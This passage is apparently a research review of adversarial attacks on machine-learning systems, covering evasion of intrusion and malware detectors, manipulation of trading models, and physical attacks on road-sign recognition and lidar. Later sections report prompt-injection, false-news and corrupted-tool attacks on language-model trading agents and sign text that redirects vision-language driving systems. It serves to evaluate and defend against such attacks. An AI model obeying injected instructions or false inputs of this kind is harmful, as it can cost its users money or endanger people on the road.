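elShehaby and Matrawy first published their argument against the practicality of these attacks in 2023, and revised it in March 2026. It runs as follows. An outsider can't reach the numbers inside a detector, so he has to change packets. To know which changes would help, he needs to know which features the detector computes and how it scales them. Many attacks that researchers describe as black-box quietly assume this knowledge. He can't easily acquire it by trial and error, because an intrusion detector sends its alerts to the security team and not to him. If he has broken in far enough to read the alerts, he can simply try variations until one gets through, and has no use for gradients. And if the detector retrains regularly, it will have changed by the time his attack is ready.

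The 2026 experiments all change the numbers directly, so none of them contradicts the point about packets. Alatawi's results show that an attacker can succeed without access to the target model, but the neural network used to build those attacks was trained on the same records and features as its targets. A real intruder without the model would need a good copy of the training data, which may be just as hard to get.

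An intruder could also buy the same commercial product and practise attacks on it. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that each customer sets up the product differently, which makes the intruder's copy a less accurate stand-in for the target's. None of these experiments measured how much less accurate it is.

They accept that some attacks are feasible. Their review of work published since 2022 identifies three routes, each with a drawback:

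- An intruder who controls an infected machine can add random padding to its packets without knowing anything about the detector. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi tested this in 2024. The padding can backfire and make the traffic easier to detect.
- He can try to infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, as Ennaji and colleagues proposed in 2025. These signs also vary with the load on the network, and watching them for long enough increases his own risk of discovery.
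- He can train a substitute model on traffic from infected machines. Debicha and colleagues did this in 2023, but assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

The argument is convincing for gradient attacks by outsiders, but less so for evasion in general, which is what the paper's title refers to. Random padding needs no gradient or knowledge of the model, and elShehaby and Matrawy themselves expect that retraining would do little to stop it.

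### Does daily retraining help?

To test the last part of their argument, elShehaby and Matrawy trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and retrained them on each new day's traffic, mixed with a sample from earlier days. The attacker had full access to the first day's model and used its gradients to attack that model and the models from the next two days. The table shows the share of malicious flows each detector caught under PGD.

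| Detector | No attack | Up-to-date gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining clearly reduced the attack's effect, even without adversarial examples in the training data. The support vector machine, which separates the classes with a single flat boundary, recovered completely. The neural network's accuracy returned to above 90%, but it still missed 10% to 14% of malicious flows, compared with practically none before the attack. The second retraining brought no further improvement.

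When testing the convolutional network, elShehaby and Matrawy altered harmless flows as well as malicious ones. This is a flaw in the test, because an intruder does not control other people's traffic and usually does not want to make it look suspicious. The network's accuracy under the up-to-date attack fell from 99.7% to 58.4%, mostly because it raised false alarms on the altered harmless flows. It still caught 92% of malicious flows.

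A day's retraining also had a surprisingly large effect, given that Alatawi's attacks carried over to entirely different kinds of model. Two versions of one network, trained a day apart, should have more in common than a neural network and a set of decision trees. The data may explain this, since Alatawi's models all learned from the same records, whereas the retrained detectors received new traffic each day. If the staged attacks differed a lot from one day to the next, retraining would have changed these models more than it changes a detector on a network where most days are alike.

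The attacker in this experiment also did not try to adapt. He could have looked for changes that fooled several days' models at once, which would have been more likely to fool the next model. Updates can also make a model vulnerable to some inputs it had previously resisted, as Angioni and colleagues found in work that elShehaby and Matrawy cite.

### Old traffic and wrong labels

All these intrusion results depend on a few public datasets. Companies rarely release their own traffic, so researchers stage attacks on a test network and record what happens. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dates from 2018, and the paper describing NF-UQ-NIDS from 2021. ACI-IoT-2023 is newer but covers only smart devices. Good results on these datasets show that a detector can recognise attacks and ordinary traffic from several years ago.

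CSE-CIC-IDS2018 also contains errors in its features and labels, as Liu and colleagues found in 2022. The May study used their corrected version, but the retraining experiment used the original. elShehaby and Matrawy cleaned the original themselves, converting thousands of numbers stored as text and removing extreme values. In one packet-length field, four records out of millions had values near 6,000 bytes, while the rest were below about 1,500. Removing such records makes training more stable, but a detector on a live network has to process unusual traffic too.

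The datasets contain too few examples of some rare attacks to give a meaningful success rate. ACI-IoT-2023 has about six examples of ARP spoofing, in which an intruder impersonates another machine on the local network, and only one was in Raj and colleagues' test set. The NF-UQ-NIDS subset has 35 flows from worms.

Common attacks, on the other hand, are heavily overrepresented in the data. About 73% of the flows in ACI-IoT-2023 are malicious, and the retraining experiment tested on roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless flows. The neural network in that experiment had a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. On a network where one flow in 1,000 is malicious, only about one in six of its alarms would be correct.

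The scores on unaltered traffic are also suspiciously high. A network with one hidden layer can reach an F1 of 0.995 in eight seconds, so the staged attacks are probably easy to tell from the background. Real intruders try to blend in, and a model that has learned only the obvious differences may have weaknesses that a model trained on harder data would not.

### Malware built to fool one detector

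Malware research has come closer to meeting the four conditions, because a tester can rewrite a program without changing its behaviour. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, used a tool that replaces instructions with equivalent ones or moves blocks of code elsewhere in the file. The tool checks the detector's response after each change and keeps the changes that help evade detection.

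They attacked three detectors that examine a program in different ways. MalConv is a neural network that reads the raw bytes. EMBER-RF is a random forest that uses summary statistics such as byte counts. ssdeep computes a fingerprint for each section of a file and looks for similar files in a database, without a learned model. The table shows the share of malware each detector caught before and after the changes.

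| Attack aimed at | MalConv | EMBER-RF | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| EMBER-RF | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

The starting figures differ between rows because the tool couldn't process every program. It handled 82% of the malware when aimed at MalConv but only 34% when aimed at EMBER-RF, since some files were too large, some couldn't be taken apart and some ran into other errors. The tool might therefore not work on the particular program an attacker wants to hide.

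Each attack did much more damage to its target than to the other two detectors. Alatawi found far more transfer between intrusion detectors, and the difference in inputs is a likely reason. Those intrusion detectors all received the same list of numbers, so a change that misled one often misled another. By contrast, moving a block of code can mislead a network that reads raw bytes while hardly changing the byte counts.

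This suggests that an ensemble of such different detectors should resist attack better than any one of them. Salman and colleagues tested this on 606 malicious and 101 harmless programs that the tool could process for all three targets. When one detector's vote was enough to block a file, the ensemble caught all the unaltered malware but also blocked 39.6% of the harmless programs, too many for a company to tolerate. When two votes were needed, it caught 94.4% of the malware and blocked only 1% of the harmless programs. After the attack on MalConv, the two-vote ensemble still caught 76.4% of the malware, while MalConv alone caught 39.8%.

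Much of that protection came from ssdeep, which did well partly because its database contained the original version of every test file. It detected 100% of the files before they were altered, and then only had to recognise the altered copies. It would have no such record of new malware. Without ssdeep's vote, the other two detectors would both have to flag a file, and the ensemble could catch no more than MalConv's 39.8%. The test is therefore good evidence that the ensemble protects against disguised versions of known malware, but much weaker evidence that it protects against new malware.

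Each attack also targeted only one detector. An attacker who knew about all three could keep only the changes that helped against all of them. Salman and colleagues argue that this would require heavier rewriting, which leaves traces. They trained a model to distinguish rewritten programs from originals and report that it could recognise the tool's work. Such a model applies the plausibility condition in practice, although an attacker could switch to another tool.

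### From one flow to a whole intrusion

A successful test of this kind shows that a detector has a weakness that someone with the stated access can exploit. The test's success rate does not measure an intruder's chance of getting through a real network, because the intrusion experiments score each flow separately. An intruder usually has to scan the network, log in somewhere, move to other machines and send data out, and each stage gives a detector another chance to catch the intruder.

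Even if a laboratory success rate carries over to real traffic, the risk depends on how often an intruder has to get past the detector and whether the attempts are independent. Suppose he has to do so five times, and each attempt succeeds 56% of the time, which is Alatawi's average. If the attempts are independent, he escapes detection altogether in about 6% of cases. If a disguise that works once always works again, his chance stays at 56%. The attempts probably aren't independent, because a disguise that exploits a blind spot once may well do so again.

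Like the fraud tests, these experiments leave out the other layers of defence. A malware scanner on the target machine may catch a program that the network detector let through, or access controls may stop an intruder that neither detected.

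## Tests of trading models on historical and simulated markets

An attacker can sometimes mislead a trading model more directly than a network detector, which requires finding packets that produce the right measurements. Exchanges publish the orders they receive, and some trading models read those orders as input, so an attacker can change the input by placing orders.

These orders make up the order book, which lists how many shares traders are offering to buy or sell at each price. High-frequency models, which trade too fast for people to check, often use the order book. Others use past prices and volumes, and some also use news and social media. Outsiders can influence all of these inputs. They can place orders and cancel them before anyone accepts, which requires capital and is illegal in the United States if they do it to deceive. They can trade, which moves the price but leaves them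 with shares that may lose value. They can also publish false news or social media posts, which costs almost nothing.

### Misleading orders

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from autumn 2019. Their models read one minute of the order book, reduced to an average price weighted by order size, and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. They were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Even profitable models of this kind are typically only a few percentage points more accurate than a simple baseline.

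The attack used the model's gradient to choose extra orders at the ten best buying and selling prices. A simple simulator kept each order on the book until a trade took place at its price, then counted the order as filled. The table shows the accuracy of one neural network per stock.

| Stock | No attack | Random orders worth over $2 million | Chosen orders | Average capital for chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
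| Ford | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about 20 times as much as Ford's and traded less, so an attacker could shift the average only in coarse steps.

This attacker had advantages that a real one could not have: he knew the model, saw the whole minute before placing his first order, and knew which prediction would turn out to be correct. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also used a substitute model to compute in advance a fixed sequence of orders meant to push predictions in a chosen direction. On Ford stock, one such sequence redirected 40% of an LSTM's correct predictions while adding less than 1% to the shares on the order book. The LSTM had seemed the hardest model to fool in the first attack, so this result suggests that gradient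 masking had protected it.

Despite the 40% figure, a trader loses little when an attacker changes one of the model's correct predictions, because most of them are luck. The model is right 36% of the time, and guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The average attack cost less than $1 before fees, since few of the orders were filled and prices fell about as often as they rose. Goldblum and colleagues did not calculate a profit. To profit, the attacker would have to buy shares, wait for the misled models to push the price up, and sell. The recorded Nasdaq prices can't show such a rise, because no misled model was trading at the time.

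### A false price feed

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, altered the prices that reach a trader without changing the market itself. Their three neural networks used 25 minutes of share prices to predict whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes, with about 67% accuracy. The team used three days of data to compute one small pattern of price changes, then added it to data from the next six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or 27 cents on a $1,100 share.

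With the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, although only half of the test cases were rises. Random changes of the same size shifted the share of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points. A pattern built for one network worked about equally well on the other two, but all three used the same training data and calculated their inputs the same way.

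The attacker in this experiment is a dishonest broker, or a hacker who has broken into the broker's systems or the broker's connection to the trader. Someone who can only place orders could not make the same changes. The main cost of the attack is therefore the break-in, and the study doesn't estimate that cost or the attacker's profit.

Retraining the model with 40% of the retraining data altered cut the share of predictions that matched the attacker's target from over 90% to about 70%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary data from almost 70% to just under 60%. That removes about half of the model's advantage over guessing, which is the source of the trader's profit. A detector trained on the attacker's own pattern raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Nehemya and colleagues also suggest comparing prices from several brokers. This is the most promising idea because a false feed differs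 from the others even when it fools the model, but extra feeds cost money and genuine feeds can be out of step by fractions of a second.

### One changed word

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked three models that predicted price movements from tweets and past prices, using data on 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The attacker could quote someone else's tweet and change a single word, but could not edit the original. In one example, replacing "filled" with "exercised" in a tweet about the mining company BHP turned a predicted rise into a predicted fall.

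The better of two search methods reversed 16% to 20% of correct predictions, depending on the model. Random word changes reversed 5% to 12%, so the search accounts for only part of the effect. The search required full access to the model.

Xie and colleagues simulated about two years of trading by an investor who followed one of the models. The investor's $10,000 fell to about $7,500 without the attack and $4,300 with it. Posting a tweet is nearly free, but the attacker does not receive the extra $3,200 that the investor loses. The attacker profits only by betting on a price movement that the investor's trades then cause. Xie and colleagues did not simulate this.

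### Training a market maker against an opponent

A market maker continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. It risks buying a lot of shares just before the price falls. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a market maker against an opponent that controlled the market's behaviour. They used a standard mathematical model of a market instead of recorded data, to separate the effect of the training from the quirks of one historical period.

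In this market, the expected number of trades on each side during a session is A × e^(−kδ), where δ is the distance between the market maker's quote and the market price. A sets how often orders arrive, and k sets how quickly the number of trades falls as the quote moves away from the price. With the standard values of 140 for A and 1.5 for k, quoting 0.67 away from the price produces about 51 trades on each side and a total profit of about 69. Quoting 0.30 away produces 89 trades on each side but a total profit of only 54.

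The game has up to 200 rounds per session, and each round works as follows:

1. Both players see the time and the market maker's inventory, which is negative if it has sold shares it does not own.
2. The market maker chooses its buying and selling prices.
3. The opponent chooses A, k and the drift, which is the average direction of the price. A and k can vary by 25% either way, and the drift can range from −5 to +5 per session.
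4. The price moves, partly at random, and some of the quotes lead to trades.
5. The market maker's reward is the change in the value of its cash and shares. The opponent's reward is the same amount with the sign reversed, and both use these rewards to improve their strategies.

After a million sessions, the opponent had learned to push the price down when the market maker held shares and up when it owed them. At the maximum drift, a market maker that held 10 shares all session would lose 50 on average, most of a normal session's profit. The market maker in training learned to keep its inventory close to zero.

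Spooner and Savani compared a market maker trained against an adversary with others trained in either a fixed market or a market with random settings for each session. They then tested all of them in the fixed market.

| Trained against | Average final wealth | Standard deviation of wealth | Standard deviation of final inventory | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 7.55 | 1.42 |
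| Random market | 66.7 | 11.8 | 7.14 | 1.36 |
| Learning opponent | 65.1 | 6.7 | 1.94 | 1.44 |

Training against the opponent reduced the market maker's average wealth by 3% but nearly halved the variation in that wealth, and prices for customers were not noticeably worse. The benefit came mainly from the opponent's control of the drift. When the opponent controlled only A or only k, the market maker did no better than one trained on the fixed market.

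Spooner and Savani also achieved much of the same result with a simpler method. They trained a market maker on the fixed market with a small penalty for holding inventory, and it reached an average wealth of 66.1 with a standard deviation of 7.4. Training against an opponent had the advantage that nobody needed to identify inventory as the problem or choose the size of the penalty.

*A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes a later version of the game, by Gašperov and Kostanjčar, in which the opponent shifts the market maker's quotes. In *Robust Market Making* (2025), the market maker can also decline to quote.

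### How this differs from a stress test

In an ordinary stress test, risk managers choose a scenario in advance, such as a 20% fall in share prices, and calculate the loss. An adversarial test searches within set limits for whatever does the most damage.

If risk managers test the market maker with a steady drift of −5, it loses 50 on average when it holds 10 shares throughout, but gains 50 and passes the test when it owes 10 shares. The learning opponent sees the inventory first and picks the harmful direction each time. Similarly, in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment, $2 million of random orders did far less damage than $24,000 of chosen ones.

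A stress test is better than an adversarial search for estimating the loss from a specific event that managers consider plausible. An adversarial search finds a damaging case but doesn't show how likely it is.

### Language-model agents

Some newer trading systems are large-language-model agents that read news, call software tools and decide what to buy or sell. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave two kinds of agent $5,000 each to trade about 100 large Nasdaq stocks, without fees, in a replay of the October market. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and actions, while a "procedural" agent followed fixed steps. The table shows their returns for the month.

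| What the attacker changed | Adaptive, no attack | Adaptive, attacked | Procedural, no attack | Procedural, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 11.6% | 5.3% | – | 5.8% |
| Instructions | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Records of past trades | 7.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% | −0.2% |
| Reported current holdings | 7.8% | 9.8% | 0.9% | −61.0% |

Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.8% return under false news as close to normal. But its other runs without an attack earned only about 1%, so the effect of the false news is unclear.

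False reports of holdings caused the largest loss. The procedural agent's software kept reporting that it owned a stock, so it kept selling and ended up owing shares in a rising market. The adaptive agent's software made the opposite error, reporting that it owned none of a stock, so it kept buying and made money because the price rose. The attack had still taken control of its trading, and the same purchases would have lost money in a month when the price fell.

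In another test, a corrupted tool reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen about 60%. The adaptive agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks, sold everything the next day when the tool reported a recovery, and a day later acted as if it still owned the Apple shares.

All of these attacks except false news require access to the agent's software. Yan and colleagues recommend that agents verify their account data. Comparing the data with the exchange's trade records, which stayed correct throughout the holdings test, would have exposed the false figures.

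Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, studied an attacker who can only post text. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, to trade 15 American stocks. False financial information changed the agent's decision in 62% of attempts, compared with 14% for text that tried to override its instructions. A false report of a chief executive's arrest succeeded every time on all 15 stocks. In a small follow-up on one stock, the same claim never succeeded once the team removed its source.

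They then tried several defences:

- **Larger models:** GPT-4o ignored fake technical indicators but still acted on 93% of the most effective false reports. GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its decision in 45% of tests across several kinds of attack, about the same as GPT-4o's 44%.
- **More news:** Adding up to 240 other headlines did not help, though none of them contradicted the false report.
- **Several agents:** When agents debated the decision, 74% of attacks succeeded. When analysts reported to a central trader, only 9% did.

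Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack when the false news item was labeled as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the item appeared as an ordinary headline. Most of the other tests used the label, so they may understate the risk.

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) found lower success rates for false news. They replaced 10% of the articles read by a team of agents trading Bitcoin and four stocks in early 2026, and got the decision they wanted in about 20% of attempts. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wang and Saxena counted any change of decision, while Na and colleagues counted only changes to the attacker's chosen action.

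The same team tampered with the input to the agent that makes the final decision and succeeded 97% of the time. A central decision-maker can filter out false news, as in Wang and Saxena's test, but it also gives an attacker with inside access a single target.

Attacks that change a trading model's decisions often cost the victim little. In Na and colleagues' test, the typical successful attack on the final agent had no effect on the value of a $100,000 portfolio. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading with $10,000 accounts and found that repeated false bad news cost each account $309 on average. Repeated false good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, but it also exposed them to larger temporary losses.

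### What replayed and simulated markets leave out

These replays are backtests, which run a strategy on recorded prices that stay the same whatever the strategy does. For one small account this hardly matters, because buying $5,000 of Apple shares doesn't move the market. It matters much more if many agents read the same false report. In Wang and Saxena's test, each attack led an agent to place orders worth about $16,000, so 1,000 agents would place $16 million of orders at nearly the same time. In a real market those orders could push up the price, and the attacker could sell at the higher price. Other traders might spot the mistake and trade against it. A backtest includes neither reaction, so it can estimate the victim's loss on a small account but not the attacker's profit.

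Language models pose another problem because they may have learned from their training data how prices moved in the test period. Na and colleagues avoided this by testing their models only on data from after training ended.

Simulated markets do react, but only in the ways their designers programmed. Spooner and Savani's opponent can change the price's direction for free, while a real manipulator has to buy or sell shares to move the price and may lose money doing so. The opponent also can't place fake orders like those in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment, because the simulated market has no order book for the market maker to read. Training against this opponent therefore provides no evidence that a market maker can withstand fake orders.

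## Physical tests of cameras and lidar on research driving models

Researchers can test a driving model by printing an altered road sign and driving a camera past it, whereas they can't disturb a real stock market to test a trading model. The camera's images include effects missing from the digital file, such as glare, motion blur, a slanted view and ink that doesn't quite match the colours on the screen.

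A physical attack can fool the model without changing how the car drives. Failures fall into three levels of increasing severity. First, the model misreads one frame, a single image from the video. Second, the tracker, which links detections from frame to frame, loses a real object or keeps a false one. Third, the car does something wrong, such as driving through a stop sign. Most physical tests count only misread frames.

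### Patterns that survive a change of view

A pattern computed for a single photograph tends to fail when the camera moves. Testers therefore search for one pattern that works reasonably well across many simulated views, a method that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018 as expectation over transformation. The search looks for the pattern δ that maximises

E[ L( f( t(x + δ) ), y ) ]

The picture of the sign is x, and x + δ is that picture with the pattern on it. The function t randomly changes the viewing conditions, such as distance, angle or brightness. The model f classifies the result, y is the correct answer, and L measures how wrong the model is. E is the average over all the viewing conditions.

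Suppose pattern A causes an error of 0.9 at 5 m but 0.1 at 10 m and 20 m, while pattern B causes 0.6 at all three distances. The search keeps B because its average error is 0.6, compared with 0.37 for A.

In practice, the computer averages over a sample of views. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, used four views at each step, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and brightness changes of up to 20%. More views would make the pattern more robust, but the computation needed rises in proportion. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, also simulated motion blur, views slanted by up to 35 degrees and a pattern that lands a few pixels off target.

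In the best-known early test, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues stuck printed black and white stickers on stop signs and misled a classifier, which only names the sign in a picture. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, repeated a version of the attack on YOLO v2, a detector, which also has to find the sign in the scene. The attack succeeded 61.0% of the time outdoors at distances of up to 30 feet, close to the original figure of 63.5%.

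### Less visible attacks on signs

Drivers and road crews can see stickers. Three studies from late 2025 tried to make the changes less conspicuous.

Ji and colleagues confined the pattern to a thin ring around the edge of the sign, away from the number or symbol that drivers look at. On stored pictures of Chinese signs, the attack's best success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%. They then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m. The attack fooled the classifier they had designed it for in 78.3% of cases, and the other three in 43% to 52%.

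The attack succeeded less often as the distance grew, and the distances tested were short. An A4 sheet is 21 cm wide, so at 1.5 m it looks about as large as a 60 cm road sign at 4 m, where a car at normal speed can no longer stop in time. Ji and colleagues cropped the photographs before classification, so no detector had to find the sign. They tested no countermeasures. Certified patch defences, which cover parts of the picture in turn, may not suit this task, because covering a digit can make one speed limit look like another, as Zimmer and colleagues point out.

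In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that a detector classifies as a sign but people take for graffiti or advertising, rather than disguising a real sign. One example resembles a stop sign with a ghost in place of the word. They filmed 60 cm posters from various angles at distances of up to 30 m, and the detector YOLO v5 misidentified them as signs in 83.3% of frames overall. The table gives the results by light level in lux.

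| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

On a sunny day, the false stop sign fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames. Ma and colleagues also tried their pictures on two production cars, and a later section covers tests of that kind.

Of 121 people, only 21% thought that the picture contained a real stop sign. The pictures were less successful at looking ordinary, as only 41% thought the picture likely to appear in daily life. When the team removed the word "STOP" from a generated sign in a related experiment, 19% of people still recognised it, compared with 82% for the model. This suggests that people and models disagree because the model relies more on shape and colour.

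Several defences look for suspicious patches and remove them. NutNet, the best of these at stopping the attack, still let 44% of the false signs through and cut the detection of genuine signs to 4%. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the false signs through, so a car could use neither for this purpose. ContraNet, which checks whether a picture's meaning matches the model's label, caught pictures without text but missed those with text.

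### Patterns in infrared light

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Zimmer and colleagues used this light to project patterns onto real signs to try to make a model misread them in a specific way, such as reading a speed limit of 100 as 30. The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter, which some carmakers leave out because it weakens night vision.

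The team tested ten patterns for each of five goals, including lowering a speed limit, turning a stop sign into a speed limit and hiding a sign. With a stationary camera, every pattern worked indoors, and 80% to 100% worked in a car park. The team then drove past the signs from 30 m away. The patterns worked in 80% to 99% of frames at 10 km/h and in 84% to 98% at 30 km/h. For safety reasons, they didn't drive faster.

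These figures come from tests in dim light, which averaged 1,000 lux on the signs, a seventh of what Ma and colleagues measured on a cloudy day. In digital tests on German signs, the attack's success rate at lowering a speed limit fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 41% at 4,000 lux. The attack is therefore mainly a danger at dusk, at night or in places such as car parks and tunnels.

Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate in digital tests from 95% to 63%, and blurring the image worked about as well. Zimmer and colleagues proposed a check that counts the separate shapes on a sign, since the projected pattern adds many. This check cut the success rate to 2% for stationary cameras and 25% for a moving one.

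The results are promising but probably overstate how well the check works, because the team set the alarm threshold using the same photographs on which it reported the results. The best threshold was 22 shapes for stationary cameras but 9 for a moving car, where distant signs show less detail. A real car would need a rule that works throughout its approach to a sign. An attacker who knew about the check could also look for patterns with fewer shapes, but nobody tested this.

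### From a wrong frame to a wrong action

Wang and colleagues examined what a car would do when it met an altered stop sign, which these frame counts do not measure. They printed full-size stop signs with published attacks on them and filmed the signs along a real road, from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance, then reproduced those misses in a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The simulated car approached each sign ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

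Averaged over all distances, the attacks succeeded in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the detector. The car never ran a stop sign.

The 71% figure for the stickers against YOLO v2 is misleading because it averages nine distance bands, and in the five beyond 20 m, YOLO v2 never detected an unaltered sign either. Between 5 and 20 m, the range that decides whether the car stops, it missed the stickered sign in 33.1% of frames. It missed a plain sign in 32.5%, calculated from the paper's figures, so the stickers made almost no difference in that range.

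The tracker provided further protection. A typical tracker starts following an object after a few detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, requires four detections to start and six misses to stop. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all of any given six frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. For a tracker that waits for 40 misses, the corresponding chance is practically zero.

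Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole car. A sign of width W at distance D appears s = Wf/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. As a car approaches at constant speed, the sign therefore appears small in many frames and large in only a few, and the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². Earlier attacks had given all sizes equal weight in the average over views. The new version weighted each size by its share of frames and ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop.

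The table shows the effect of the redesign. Its last column averages over the speeds that Wang and colleagues compared, which were 25 mph for YOLO v2, 25 and 30 mph for YOLO v3, and all three speeds for YOLO v5.

| Detector | Missed frames, all distances | Missed frames, distances that decide the stop | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 70% |
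| YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 60% |

The original attacks were thus weak partly because they were designed for the wrong target. With gentler braking, one of them still made the car drive through the stop sign at 35 mph in 20% of runs using Apollo's tracker settings and 50% using those of Autoware, another driving system. Harder braking returned both rates to zero.

The simulation may also have overstated how well the car would perform, because it dropped detections at random within each distance band. Real misses probably come in runs, since a pattern that works at 18 m is likely to work at 17 m, and a tracker drops an object after a run of misses.

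Making a car detect a false sign should be easier than hiding a real one, because Apollo's tracker accepts an object after only four detections. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while older false signs never did. The detector recognised the new sign from 30 m away but an older one only from about 15 m, too late to affect the car's decision.

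Consistency checks build on the tracker by looking for objects whose class or size changes implausibly over time. Zimmer and colleagues expect these checks to do little against infrared patterns, because the false reading flickered only once in one video of 163 frames. But they didn't run any of the checks, and they didn't connect the camera to a driving system, so their attack's effect on a car's actions is unknown.

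Another countermeasure is a second sensor. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) simulated a car travelling at 85 km/h that braked with constant force once it detected a stop sign. An altered sign delayed detection, and the car stopped about 10 m too late. With a side camera that could trigger full braking, it stopped 3 m before the sign. With only the original camera, but with braking force matched to the car's speed and distance, it stopped 7 m before the sign. This suggests that the original braking rule caused much of the problem. Two cameras also offer less protection than two different kinds of sensor, since one pattern might fool both cameras.

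### False lidar returns

Lidar measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to return. A return after 100 billionths of a second means that something is 15 m away. In a spoofing attack, someone fires another laser at the sensor so that it records objects that don't exist. False returns can also displace real ones, which makes a real object disappear from the sensor's data.

Newer lidars can vary the time between pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict when to send fake ones. Some also give each pulse a signature and reject returns that lack it. These measures don't help against a mirror, which reflects the sensor's own pulses. In outdoor tests for *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used one mirror to hide a traffic cone from a car's lidar and another to make a roadside structure appear in the car's path. A person drove the car at less than 8 km/h, so the tests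 covered only slow approaches and didn't measure how the car would react when driving itself.

Other tests attacked the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which software calculates by matching lidar scans. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers targeted a moving robot outdoors with equipment that can follow a target up to 50 m away. They could inject false points into only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers, but still caused position errors of several metres. Errors that large could make a car leave its lane even if it detects every object correctly.

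A newer version, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three positioning methods in an outdoor test on a small sensor rig. The rig included a motion sensor, which some positioning methods combine with lidar, so adding one is not a sufficient defence. Neither test involved a car at road speed. Both used older lidar models, so they don't show how well the attacks would work against the timing and signature protections of newer sensors.

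According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), hiding an object causes a crash only if the object is nearby and stays hidden continuously, and if the car relies on its lidar more than on its other sensors. A camera that still detects the object can therefore prevent the crash if the software gives its data enough weight.

### Signs that give instructions

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which can describe a scene and read any text in it, so a sign can mislead them with plain words instead of a pattern that exploits their vision. *CHAI* (2025) showed that text in a scene can change what robots and other machines that act in the physical world do next, whereas most sign tests measure only whether a model misreads individual frames. Another 2025 method, SceneTAP, designs text that fits naturally into its surroundings, and it remained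 effective under real-world conditions, according to the summary in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026).

The 2026 study examines text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. The model may still reach the right answer, but a car at 30 mph travels 13 m for every second of delay. A design like Waymo's, which leaves real-time control to faster software, should be less exposed to such delays than one that waits for the language model before braking.

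To defend against false signs, Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to pay more attention to text, so that they no longer mistake a red octagon with a picture of a ghost in place of the word "STOP" for a stop sign. That makes sense for a detector that only identifies signs, but a model that can act on what it reads also needs a way to tell an official sign from a poster with instructions on it.

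## Simulated traffic that searches for driving failures

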